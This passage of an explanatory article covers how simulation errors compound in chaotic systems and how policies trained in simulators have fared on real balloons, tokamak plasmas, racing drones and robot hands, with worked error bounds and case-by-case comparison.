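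ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is learned almost entirely from data. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2025) report that it can run indefinitely without breaking down, at about 1,500 simulated years per day. It reproduced the trend in global temperature over the past 80 years and the atmosphere's response to El Niño. But when they changed sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately, its responses were not entirely realistic. The two rose together in the historical record, so the data contained little information about their separate effects. A simulator learned from records would have the same problem with an agent that can change one thing while leaving the rest alone.

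### Systems that no algorithm can learn

More data would help with some of these problems, but not all. Matthew Colbrook, Igor Mezić and Alexei Stepanenko (2026) constructed systems that no algorithm can learn reliably, even from unlimited data. According to the University of Cambridge, where Colbrook works, no algorithm can do better than a coin toss on the hardest of these problems.

Their work concerns a method that follows measurements instead of states. Suppose F moves a system one step forward and g is something one can measure about it, such as its temperature. The Koopman operator K turns g into the measurement one would get a step later:

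(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even when F is not, so applying K to a sum of two measurements gives the sum of the results. Researchers can then look for patterns in K that repeat, grow or fade at a steady rate, and use them to describe the system's long-term behaviour. But in a chaotic system, K often has a continuous spread of frequencies and no separate patterns.

Colbrook and his co-authors give two main reasons for failure. The patterns may be hidden or too hard to tell apart, or there may be no way to tell when the algorithm has enough data. The rippled tent map gives an idea of how the second can happen. However finely someone measures the map, ripples too small to detect could still change its long-run statistics. Finer measurements would rule out some of these ripples, but smaller ones would remain possible.

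The result is about the worst case. Colbrook and his co-authors designed their systems to make algorithms fail. Such systems exist, but the weather or a warehouse may not be one of them. The university's suggestion that the same instability may explain why chatbots make things up is speculation. The researchers also sorted problems by how many successive stages of learning they need, and produced an algorithm with guaranteed error bounds. On more than 40 years of Arctic sea ice data, it outperformed leading AI models while running on an ordinary laptop.

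## How simulation error grows when an agent acts on it

Long-run statistics describe a system that runs by itself, but an agent changes the system as it acts. Training compares policies by the rewards they collect in simulated runs. In a chaotic system, the bound on error in the simulated state grows exponentially over time, while the standard bound on error in a policy's total reward has no term for chaos.

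### Errors in a rollout

Suppose a simulator that starts from any true state predicts the next state to within ε. In a rollout, each later step starts from a prediction that is already slightly wrong. The rules stretch or shrink that existing error by at most a factor L, the Lipschitz constant. This is the largest ratio, over all pairs of states, between their distance after one step and their distance before it. The simulator then adds a new error of at most ε. If eₙ is the error after n steps,

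eₙ₊₁ ≤ L eₙ + ε

Starting with no error, this gives ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps the sum is

e_H ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply εH if L is exactly 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for random systems as well as deterministic ones, measuring error by how far probability would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. In their proof, the simulator and the real system receive the same fixed list of actions, so the agent is acting in open loop.

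With ε = 0.001 and L = 1.1, the error is at most 0.016 after 10 steps but could reach 1.16 after 50. If the states span a range of width 1, the prediction could be worthless by then. With L = 0.9, the error stays below ε/(1 − L) = 0.01 however long the rollout lasts. At L = 1.1, making each step ten times more accurate adds only about 24 steps (ln 10/ln 1.1) to the usable rollout, because its length grows with the logarithm of accuracy, as the predictability horizon does.

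L is the most that any single step can stretch an error, while the Lyapunov exponent λ measures the average rate of stretching along a typical path. L is therefore at least e^λ when time is counted in steps, so the bound usually overstates the error.

Asadi and his co-authors also showed that L can be the smaller of the real system's constant and the simulator's. A very smooth simulator therefore makes L small, but it makes ε large if the real system is chaotic. Suppose the real rules double the distance between two states that are d apart, and the simulator shrinks it to 0.9d or less. The simulator must then be wrong by at least 0.55d about one of the two states. Limiting L can still help when a learned model is rougher than the system it imitates.

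### Measured errors in learned models

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks on simple systems whose stability they could adjust. The system's own dynamics affected prediction error most, as the bound suggests. In clearly stable systems, the error soon levelled off. As the systems approached instability, predictions became much worse, and in unstable systems the errors grew too fast to plot. Changing the network's size made little difference, and neither did increasing the number of variables from 3 to 81, as long as the strength of their interactions stayed limited. Random disturbances made predictions worse from the start but did not make the errors grow faster.

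Lambert and colleagues also trained networks on 100 runs of the Lorenz system and tested them on new runs of 200 steps. The errors stopped growing at roughly the distance between the system's two wings, but a prediction that can land on the wrong wing can't get much worse. They say predictions are usually already useless for control by the time errors level off. In one of their examples, though, the predicted path mostly ran ahead of the true one instead of quickly leaving it. A simulator with that fault might still show an agent the right sequence of events at the wrong times.

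*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of world model. Each model saw 10 true steps, then predicted the next 90 given the actions but no further observations. The table gives the mean squared error for a ball circling on a string, a spinning top and the video game Pong. The tasks use different units, so errors are comparable only within a column.

| World model | Ball on a string | Spinning top | Pong |
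|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (from DreamerV3) | 0.823 | 341.6 | 1,095 |
| Transformer | 0.978 | 64.1 | 546 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 0.018 | 2.32 | 333 |
| MoSim | 0.0012 | 0.632 | 2,684 |

MoSim learns equations for how fast each quantity changes, which suits rigid bodies but not the abrupt changes in Pong. Its errors grew exponentially with rollout length, faster than those of the other models. It was still the most accurate on both physical tasks after 90 steps, presumably because its errors started so small. This is consistent with the rollout bound, which is lower for a model with ε = 0.00001 and L = 1.1 than for one with ε = 0.001 and L = 1 for the first 68 steps, and higher after that.

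On the spinning top, errors built up while the top was wobbling but fell later in the rollout. Li and colleagues think they fell because friction eventually brings the top to rest, which makes its state easy to predict.

These tests use small, clean environments, but the problem persists in larger ones. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) does too, but it argues that a world model needs to simulate only what an agent can act on. On that view, the error that matters is in the rewards an agent can expect.

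### Errors in a policy's value

If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, a policy's value is at most 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100, and rewards more than a few hundred steps away contribute little.

For this bound, ε measures errors in probabilities instead of distances. Take the difference between the real and simulated probability of each possible next state, ignore the signs, and add the differences up. The sum is 0 if the probabilities agree exactly and 2 if they don't overlap at all. Let ε be the largest such sum from any state. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, says that if the simulator gets the rewards right, a policy's real and simulated values differ by at most

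γε/(2(1 − γ)²)

This is because the simulator sends at most ε/2 of the probability to the wrong states at each step. At worst, all the future reward from those states is lost, which is γ(ε/2)/(1 − γ) after discounting by one step. Summing this loss over every step, again with discounting, divides it by another 1 − γ.

This counts some errors more than once. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the repeated errors can add up to more than the whole probability. They tracked the part on which the simulator and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − ε/2)^t after t steps. This gives a lower bound on the damage that is still safe to quote:

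1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

No general bound can be lower, because they found a case that reaches it exactly. In the real environment, the agent earns 1 at every step for ever. In the simulator, it has a chance of ε/2 at each step of falling into a state where it never earns anything again. For ε = 0.01, the two bounds are:

| Discount γ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
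|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

A simulator that assigns just half a per cent of the probability to the wrong outcomes at each step can be almost useless for judging long tasks. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from training simulators differently, because a sharper analysis cannot remove the error's dependence on the number of steps.

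Real simulators may do better than the worst case. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the simulator, so errors elsewhere don't affect the average.

### Why the Lyapunov exponent is missing

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the error in a simulated value into two parts. Response error comes from misjudging the reward for an action in a given state, and state-displacement error comes from putting the agent in the wrong states. Chaos makes displacement worse, but the agent can lose at most all of its future reward. The simulation lemma already allows for that loss as soon as a simulated ball is a millimetre from the real one, so its bound doesn't change if chaos turns the millimetre into a metre.

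For the same reason, the lemma is useless for a deterministic system with exact positions, whether the system is chaotic or as predictable as a pendulum. If the simulator puts the ball at 10.000 cm and it actually goes to 10.001 cm, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap, so ε = 2. Even Lobel and Parr's bound then allows an error of γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99.

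Asadi and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far apart the predictions are, but then L returns. If the reward changes by at most K for each unit of distance, their bound on the value error is

γKε/((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

where ε is again a distance. The formula requires γL to be less than 1, so that discounting shrinks later rewards faster than the errors grow. With L = 1.1, γ must be below about 0.91, which makes the agent look only about 11 steps ahead.

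Noise in the real system can make the simulation lemma useful again. Suppose rough surfaces spread the ball's next position over a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, and the simulator has the same curve with its centre 0.001 cm off. The curves overlap almost completely, so ε is about 0.008. With γ = 0.99, Lobel and Parr's bound is then about 28 out of 100, and it falls to about 4 if the centre is 0.0001 cm off. Neither figure depends on the Lyapunov exponent. But the noise has to exist in the real system. If it were added only to the simulator, the simulator would predict a spread of positions for a ball that always lands at one exact point.

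A coarser description can have the same effect. The doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, is chaotic, but if we record only whether x is above or below one half at each step, the records for a typical starting value look exactly like tosses of a fair coin. A simulator that tosses a coin therefore has ε = 0, even though it contains no information about x. It would give the right value for any policy whose rewards depend only on the records.

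Similarly, the pinball team could record only whether each shot drains or returns to the flipper, which is the kind of detail a value-equivalent model keeps. This works if the record contains everything that helps predict the outcome of the next shot. If a fast return makes the next shot harder, the team has to record the ball's speed too.

### Steering a chaotic system

An agent that keeps observing its environment can also stop errors from growing. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system on a regular course. The fish pond from the debate about climate models, which follows the rule p → 4p(1 − p), illustrates their method.

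At p = 3/4 the population stays the same from one step to the next, but any small deviation doubles and changes sign. Suppose a manager can change the growth rate from 4 to 4 + u for one step. A small deviation e from 3/4 then becomes approximately

e → −2e + (3/16)u

The manager can cancel the deviation by choosing u = (32/3)e. If u can't be larger than 0.1, this works only when the population is within about 0.009 of the target, so the manager waits until it gets that close. Because the population is chaotic, it wanders over the whole range and comes this close about once every 70 steps on average. Once it does, tiny corrections keep it there.

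The manager doesn't need a very accurate simulator. Suppose deviations grow by a factor of s at each step in the simulator, instead of the true factor of 2. The manager's correction then turns a deviation e into (s − 2)e, which is smaller than e as long as s is between 1 and 3. The simulator's growth factor could therefore be wrong by almost 50 per cent, which would ruin its forecasts, and the manager could still learn to control the pond from it. Measurement errors don't build up either. If the manager's count is off by m, the next deviation is about 2m, but the following correction is based on a new count.

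Feedback inside a simulator can make a rollout less accurate. Lambert and colleagues found that errors on three simulated robot tasks were about ten times larger when each action was chosen from the predicted state instead of replayed from a recording. A wrong state then also produced a wrong action. But many of the controllers had randomly chosen settings, so the result is weak evidence about a policy trained to correct errors.

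Feedback is less effective when sensing is slow. If the manager counts the fish only every n steps, an error m in the count grows to a deviation of about 2ⁿm by the next count. With m = 0.0001, the manager can wait at most six steps before the population is too far away to bring back. A count ten times as accurate extends this limit to nine steps. An agent with slow sensors may therefore gain more from making them faster than from making them more precise.

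Feedback also can't undo an irreversible action, though it can help with later attempts. The simulator therefore has to predict the consequences correctly before an agent demolishes a wall or cuts tissue in an operation.

Late rewards cause a different problem. The pond manager knew the target was 3/4. An irrigation agent can hold soil moisture at 30 per cent by measuring it every hour, but it learns only at harvest whether 30 per cent was the right target. Choosing the target therefore still depends on simulating the whole season, however often the agent measures the moisture.

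### Policies that exploit the simulator

The bounds on value compare one policy's performance in the simulator and in the real environment, but training also uses the simulator to choose the policy. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the simulator falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the value error. The factor is two because the simulator can underestimate the value of the best real policy by the full error and overestimate the value of the chosen policy by the same amount.

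Overrating a policy is more dangerous than underrating it, because training selects policies with high scores. Suppose 100 pinball policies would each average 500 points on the real machine, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 50. The highest simulated score will be about 625 on average. Among a million equally good policies, it will be about 740.

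A learning algorithm can do more harm than picking a policy that scored well by luck, because it can adjust a policy to reach states where the simulator is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation. For example, a bug might let a ball wedged between two disks score a hit every millisecond. If this happened in only one random game in a million, it would barely affect the simulator's average error. But a trained policy might try to wedge the ball in every game. A simulator that was accurate in the states an early policy visited may therefore be badly wrong in those a later policy visits.

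In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues reduced this problem with model-based policy optimization, which uses short branched rollouts. Each rollout starts from a state recorded in the real environment and simulates only a few steps. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1.1, the error is at most 0.006 after five steps, compared with at most 1.16 after 50. Short rollouts also give a policy less chance to reach states where the simulator is badly wrong.

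The short rollouts don't show what happens later, so the program also learns to estimate the future reward from the state where each one stops. Lambert and colleagues point out that this gives up much of the benefit of having a model, the ability to look ahead. The method also needs recordings from the real environment, and new ones as the policy changes, so it can't fully replace real experience.

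Developers can also train several world models, called an ensemble, and check whether they agree. Suppose five models predict that a trick shot will score 900, 40, 60, 30 and 50 points, while all of them give a ramp shot about 500. A program that used only the first model would choose the trick shot, but one that judged each shot by its lowest predicted score would choose the ramp shot. However, the models may agree because they share a mistake. If the recordings all come from a new machine, none of the five will predict what happens when its flippers wear out. In chaotic regions, even nearly correct models may disagree after many steps, so comparing their single-step predictions is a better test of what they have learned.

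### Exploding gradients

Some simulators can calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change to each of a policy's weights would change its reward. A learning algorithm uses the gradient to determine which way to adjust each weight. The simulator calculates it by multiplying the slopes from every step between an action and its effect on the reward. If each slope is 1.1, the product after 400 steps is about 4 × 10¹⁶.

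The Lyapunov exponent therefore matters here, although the simulation lemma does not include it. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes a direct mathematical link between a network's Lyapunov exponents and how fast its gradients grow or vanish during training, and a positive exponent makes the gradients explode.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, explain why an exact gradient can be useless. They plot the function

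0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

which is a wide bowl covered in ripples. The ripples are never more than 0.1 above or below the bowl, but their slope can reach 0.1w/π, which grows without limit as w increases. The gradient at any point mostly shows the direction of the nearest ripple, while the learning algorithm needs to find the bottom of the bowl. Averaging the function over nearby points removes most of the ripples, and a program can estimate the slope of that average just by comparing scores.

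One test of this used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Averaging over the policy's random choices made the relation between its weights and its score much smoother, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps. Trained with gradients through all 400 steps, the robot learned nothing useful, despite an extensive search for better settings. Capping the size of the gradients didn't help either. Cutting the calculation into shorter pieces worked, but only for a narrow range of lengths. When the pieces were too short, the robot usually learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet.

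Whether the gradients exploded also depended on the policy. When Metz and colleagues shrank one set of initial weights to a hundredth of their size, the gradients hardly grew. Chaos in a simulator thus depends partly on how the agent behaves in it, as in the fish pond.

Exploding gradients need not prevent training, because many algorithms never differentiate the simulator. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts a policy using only the rewards from sampled runs, and it easily outperformed all the gradient-based attempts on the robot. However, such methods may need many more runs when a policy has many weights.

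*Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports substantial evidence that methods without gradients can beat methods that use correct gradients. In its own experiments, a program had to work out the stiffness of springs in a simulated chain from where the chain ended up. The experiments compared the exact gradient of the simulator's calculation with an approximation that treated the simulator's equations as fully solved. When the same simulator had produced the target, the approximation usually did about as well, even with only two rounds of calculation per time step, where it typically pointed about 60 degrees away from the exact gradient. But when the target came from a more accurate simulator, the exact gradient won all 40 trials with two rounds per time step, with an error about a hundred times smaller. Targets measured on a real chain would also come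 from outside the simulator, so testing on the simulator's own output could make a poor gradient look good enough.

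## What happened when agents trained in simulation met real physics

Error bounds describe the worst case when a policy is transferred from a simulator to the real world. Engineers have tried this with balloons, plasmas, drones and robot hands, and the results do not match how hard the tasks look. Policies trained in simulation have held a plasma at millions of degrees in place, but robots still often fail to pull open a door.

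### Balloons and gliders

Loon, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons could steer only by rising or sinking to find a wind blowing the right way. Each balloon could measure the wind only along its own path, and forecasts of the wind elsewhere were often wrong. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare et al., 2020) describes a policy trained to keep a balloon near a fixed point.

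Their simulator added random variations to reconstructions of past winds, so the policy trained in many plausible wind conditions rather than in a forecast of the winds a particular balloon would meet. The policy also received an estimate of how uncertain the wind was at each height. According to *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020), it trained for tens of millions of simulated hours. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped write the program that the policy was meant to replace.

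In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with the learned policy over Peru and another nearby with the old program. The learned policy stayed closer to its target throughout, though a single pair of balloons could differ by luck. Loon then ran a longer test over the Pacific, where the old program was known to do very well. Over 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, the learned policy kept its balloons within 50 km of the target more of the time than the old program did, and used less power. The old program tended to move balloons quickly towards the centre and overshoot, while the learned policy let them drift slowly within the 50 km range.

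Loon put the policy into regular service, but the company closed in 2021. In *The Balloon Learning Environment*, Greaves and Castro (2022) released a public, simulated version of the problem for other researchers.

The task is slow, even though the winds are chaotic. A balloon drifting at 10 metres per second needs almost an hour and a half to cover 50 km, and the policy could adjust the balloon's height every few minutes. If the balloon left the area, the policy could try other heights to find a wind that would bring it back.

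Thermals, the columns of rising warm air that birds and gliders use to climb, change much faster. One glider learned to soar in them from real flights, though people sometimes cite it as a success for simulated training. Simulation had helped at an earlier stage. In 2016, Gautam Reddy and his colleagues trained virtual gliders in computed turbulence to find out what a glider needs to sense. The cues that mattered most were whether the upward wind was strengthening along the glider's path and whether it was stronger under one wing than the other. The most useful thing to control was the bank angle. *Learning to soar in turbulent environments* also reported that the virtual gliders learned to fly more cautiously as the turbulence grew.

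In *Glider soaring via reinforcement learning in the field* (2018), Reddy, Wong-Ng and colleagues then used those cues on a real glider with a two-metre wingspan. They sorted each cue into three levels and the bank angle into five, which made 45 situations, and used 15 days of flights to learn the best action in each. They then compared 49 flights under the learned policy with 37 in which the glider turned at random, in three-minute trials over five days. The learned policy improved the median climb rate by 0.35 metres per second. This shows the glider had learned something useful, although random turning is a weak baseline.

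Besides choosing the right cues, the team had to work out how to measure them on a real glider. The glider's own pitching distorted its estimate of the wind, so they modelled that motion and subtracted it. The difference in wind between the wings was too noisy to measure directly, so they inferred it from how far the glider rolled away from the bank angle it was set to hold. Salk Institute (2018) quotes one of the researchers, Terrence Sejnowski, as saying that they had successfully applied their simulation work to a real glider. They used what they had learned in simulation about which cues to measure, but the policy itself was learned from real flights over California.

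### Plasma in a magnetic field

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a hot plasma away from the walls, with the eventual aim of producing fusion power. Tall, narrow plasmas perform better than round ones but are unstable. Unless something corrects it, a small drift up or down grows within milliseconds and the plasma hits the wall.

Degrave and colleagues (2022), a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, trained neural networks in simulation to control the centre's tokamak, TCV. The networks read its magnetic sensors and set the voltages on 19 coils 10,000 times a second. At that rate, an error that grew by a factor of e every millisecond would grow by only about 10 per cent between corrections.

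The simulator solved the equations for the balance between the plasma's pressure and the magnetic field. It left out the turbulence inside the plasma and summarized the pressure and current there with a few numbers, which the team varied from run to run within ranges taken from past experiments. To keep the policy from exploiting the simulator's errors, the team stopped the run and penalized the policy when it reached conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, so it learned to avoid them.

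An ordinary controller started each real plasma and then handed control to the network, which needed no further training. The network held the plasma in several shapes, and in one experiment kept two separate plasmas in the chamber for 200 milliseconds. These were demonstrations on individual pulses, so they don't show how often such a controller would fail in years of daily use.

The omitted turbulence did little harm because the shape of a plasma depends mostly on the forces that the simulator included. Researchers have relied more on data for problems that start in the plasma's interior. Seo and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to prevent tearing instabilities, in which the magnetic field breaks and reconnects inside the plasma. Their simulator was a neural network fitted to past pulses of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, and they then tested the agent on the real machine.

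Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the end of a pulse, when operators reduce the current and several instabilities become more likely. Their simulator combined physical equations with a network trained on 311 TCV pulses, only five of them in the high-performance conditions that matter for a reactor. Reinforcement learning in this simulator produced ways of reducing the current that performed measurably better in real experiments. Their advance prediction for a plasma with 20 per cent more current than the baseline was also accurate, though this was a small extrapolation and TCV already had a long operating record. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was working on control for SPARC, a larger tokamak then still under construction, so the first simulators have to be built without data from the machine.

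### Fast flight

Swift, a racing drone built at the University of Zurich, was also an unstable machine that needed fast feedback to control. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) raced it against three human champions on an indoor course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time. The policy issued a new command 100 times a second, so at 80 km/h the drone travelled about 22 cm between commands.

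The basic simulator modeled the drone's motion reasonably well but left out some of the forces from the air around its rotors. It also left out the errors in the position estimates the drone made from its camera and motion sensors. The team flew the drone around the real course, measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and added models of both differences to the simulator. They then trained the policy further.

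The simulator also didn't include an opponent. Of Swift's ten defeats, four followed a collision with the other drone, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two Swift was slower. Human pilots can sometimes keep flying after a collision, but nobody had trained Swift to do that. Other teams' drones have since beaten human champions too, including one from Delft University of Technology at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025.

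Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, trained a network on 20,000 simulated flights of ten seconds each, and no real ones. The network predicts abstract representations, as LeCun, one of the co-authors, had proposed in 2022. The simulator included drag and the delay in the motors' response, but not wind. It simulated 500 versions of the drone, with mass and thrust up to 50 per cent above or below the real values. A controller on board the real drone used the network to compare plans covering less than a second, carried out the first step of the best one, and planned again.

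The drone flew five outdoor courses five times each. Its average distance from the intended path ranged from 0.24 metres on a slow circle to 0.45 metres on the fastest course, where it reached 7.2 metres per second. That would be accurate enough for inspecting a field, but perhaps not for flying through a narrow gap.

A comparison with an ordinary network, which predicts each state from the last, shows how much feedback contributes. When both networks had to predict a stretch of flight without new observations, the position error averaged 8.80 metres for the ordinary network and 1.43 metres for the new one. In real flight, with constant corrections, the ordinary network's error was only 0.39 to 0.61 metres, and the difference between the two networks shrank from sixfold to about a half. The ordinary network could therefore fly the drone despite its poor predictions, although the comparison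 is rough because the predictions and the flights were separate tests.

Rao and colleagues also attached a 300-gram payload and, separately, changed the propellers. The drone handled both changes, with errors between 0.33 and 0.53 metres. They say their training data did not cover these situations. But 300 grams is only 23 per cent of the drone's 1.3 kg, well within the range of masses it had trained with, so the payload was more a test of the randomization than of unfamiliar conditions.

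### A cube, a table and a door

Once a robot touches things, small errors matter in a different way. A finger either grips or slips, and a millimetre can decide which.

The robot hand that Akkaya and colleagues trained in 2019 could solve a Rubik's Cube, but not reliably. They gave the best policy ten attempts at a difficult scramble that took 43 moves, counting turns of a face and flips of the whole cube. It got halfway in six attempts and finished in two. If every move were equally risky, a 20 per cent success rate would mean that each move succeeded about 96 per cent of the time (0.963⁴³ ≈ 0.2). Because there were only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent.

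The hand also had help from a conventional program that worked out which moves would solve the cube, so the network only had to carry them out. Sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the hand had to get those angles from cameras as well, it reached halfway in two of ten attempts and never finished. In *Handle with care*, Smith puts the project's simulated practice at about 13,000 years.

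In 2017, OpenAI wrote that it expected general-purpose robots to come from training entirely in simulation, followed by a little self-calibration. When the company gave up robotics, Wiggers (2021) recalled the prediction in *AI Weekly* and thought it was increasingly proving correct. For handling objects, however, much of the industry instead paid people to operate robots and record the results.

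In March 2026, the research institute Ai2 claimed that simulation could be enough to train robots for the real world. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained policies on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in more than 200,000 virtual scenes. Scripted programs with full information about each scene moved the robot, and the policies learned to imitate them from camera images. The researchers randomized lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. They also disturbed the programs' actions and included failed grasps followed by new attempts, so the policies learned what to do when something went wrong.

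The team tested each policy in 120 real trials, in four settings at two institutions. The robot arm had to pick up and place objects it had not seen before. The team's best policy succeeded in 79.2 per cent of trials, compared with 39.2 per cent for π₀.₅, a leading policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. Another of the team's policies copied the design of π₀, an earlier model in the same family, but was trained only on the simulated data. It succeeded in 46.5 per cent of trials, well ahead of the original π₀, so much of the gain probably came from the data.

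Ai2 trained its policies without any data from real robots, but the best one was built on a model that had already learned from large numbers of images with text. The researchers froze the part that processes images so that it wouldn't adapt to quirks of the simulator. The policy therefore learned how to move the robot in simulation, while its ability to interpret images still came largely from recordings of the real world.

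Doors were much harder. To open a pull door, the robot has to keep hold of the handle while backing out of the way. In nine real trials on three doors, the robot grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. Hardware faults interfered with some trials, and nine is too few to give a reliable rate. But this result doesn't support the paper's claim to show "conclusively" that simulated data are sufficient for robots that can do many tasks. Companies with far more hardware experience have trouble with doors too. Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) asked researchers connected with Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Agility's Digit, two of the leading humanoid robots, whether their machine could handle any set of stairs or doorway. One said "Not reliably," and the other did not think the problem was totally solved.

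### Pushes, hammers and cloth

Some of the difficulty comes from friction itself. Yu and colleagues (2016), in *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, had an industrial robot push flat objects across different materials while it recorded their positions and the forces on them. The robot could repeat its movements very precisely, but the objects did not always follow the same path. Friction varied from place to place on a surface and changed with use.

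Pushing a block with one fingertip is unstable. If the block turns slightly to one side, the push turns it further, much as gravity tips a leaning pole. Tiny differences in friction can therefore decide which way the block turns. A simulator with a single friction value predicts only one path, although the real push has several possible outcomes. Better equations would not fix this unless someone also measured the surface's friction point by point. A simulator can still produce a realistic spread of outcomes, and a robot that watches the block can correct its path with another push.

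Hammering allows less correction, because the blow is over by the time a robot senses that the hammer has twisted in its grip. The robot can try again, but the nail may now be bent, and the simulator has to model that accurately too. Timothy Lee took his example of the failed hammering experiment from his colleague Kai Williams, who wrote about the shortage of robot data in Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* (2026).

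Soft objects such as shirts add another problem because they can change shape in so many ways. The World Economic Forum's *We are making robots more capable of handling objects* (2019) explained that simulators for soft materials and fluids relied on approximations that caused errors when real robots used them, while most learned simulators then handled only rigid objects. Robots can now handle some cloth, but much of the progress has come from real demonstrations. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π₀.₅, reports that its robots can fold an inside-out T-shirt and use a key, and that they learned one difficult task from about eight hours of data.

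Such data remain scarce. Williams writes that the largest open collection of robot demonstrations has 3,500 hours. The Rubik's Cube hand was trained on more than 100 million hours of simulated practice, over 30,000 times as much. One start-up has offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it can film its cleaners and sell the recordings to robotics companies. The companies would not need these recordings if simulators modelled scrubbing and wiping well enough.

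The clearest measurement of how often success in simulation carries over to reality comes from RoboBuilder, an MIT system described in *ИИ спроектировал роботов для реальной полосы препятствий* (2026). Its four AI agents designed 12,774 small robots and wrote their control programs. The robots had to cross ten kinds of obstacle, each at three levels of difficulty. The researchers built 135 designs that had passed in simulation, and 66 per cent of them worked in reality.

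Tyres slipped, joints came apart, gears disengaged and loads shifted on slopes. The 66 per cent result came after the researchers had adjusted the simulator to match real measurements and videos. Model exploitation probably caused part of the shortfall, since the agents kept changing their designs until one passed.

Other surprises come from things nobody thought to include in the simulation. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot from Fauna Robotics that could walk on almost every surface until an unusually rough carpet tripped it, after which the company bought a lot of carpets. Fetch Robotics tested warehouse robots in a simulation where workers always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this small difference had a huge effect on the system's performance.

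### What separates success from failure

The main cases differ in how fast the agents could sense changes, whether they could recover from mistakes, how well the governing equations were known, and how much real data was used. Any one of these differences could explain why some policies transferred and others did not.

| Case | Time between decisions | After a mistake | Real data behind the simulator |
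|---|---|---|---|
| Loon balloon | Minutes | Finds a wind back | Records of past winds |
| TCV plasma | 0.0001 s | Loses the plasma | Ranges from past pulses |
| Swift | 0.01 s | Usually crashes | Flights on the course |
| SkyJEPA | About 0.01 s | Returns to its path | The drone's specifications |
| Rubik's Cube hand | 0.08 s | May drop the cube | Calibration of the hand |
| MolmoBot arm | About 0.5 s | Tries again | No robot recordings |

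Training in simulation can work even when mistakes are not recoverable. Losing the plasma or crashing the drone ends the attempt, but in both cases the policy could correct an error long before it became serious, and the simulator rested on well-understood equations. The arm that moved objects around a table had neither advantage. It got a new observation only about every half-second, and friction between a gripper and an unfamiliar object is hard to model. But a missed grasp usually leaves the object on the table, and the arm had been trained to try again. The cube hand was an intermediate case. Its feedback was fairly quick, but it had to make 43 moves without dropping the cube, which would have ended the attempt.

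Across these cases, a policy needed either feedback fast enough to prevent serious mistakes or a task that could succeed despite them. Hammering and opening doors offer little of either. During contact, a harmless error can grow large enough to ruin the attempt before the robot's next observation, and this is often when the robot sees least. Zaki Hussein, who runs the touch-sensor company Touchlab, told Smith that a robot's hand blocks its own camera just as it grasps something. Hussein has a commercial interest in this claim, but the geometry supports it.

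Walking also involves contact, and it transfers well. Freethink's *These robot legs taught themselves to walk* describes an earlier Berkeley experiment in which a policy learned in a fast simulator and then had to pass a test in a slower, more accurate one. The real legs could then cross slippery ground, carry loads and recover from a shove without further adjustment. Like Figure's robot, they could correct their balance as they went. An unfamiliar floor can still trip a walking robot, though, as happened with Fauna's robot on carpet.

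Real data matter most when they describe something that the equations miss. Swift's practice flights provided such data about the air around its rotors. IAIFI, a physics and AI institute, describes how researchers similarly used real measurements to model the motors of a four-legged robot with an arm, so that lifting and throwing would carry over from simulation. Measurements help only if the robot behaves consistently, and RAI Institute, a robotics research centre, lists both repeatable robot performance and accurate simulation as requirements for transfer.

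This explanation fits the cases, but there are only a few of them, and the teams behind them chose the tasks and which results to publish. The cases also differ in many other ways, including money and computing power. A better test would use one task, such as opening a door, and vary only how often the robot senses the handle.

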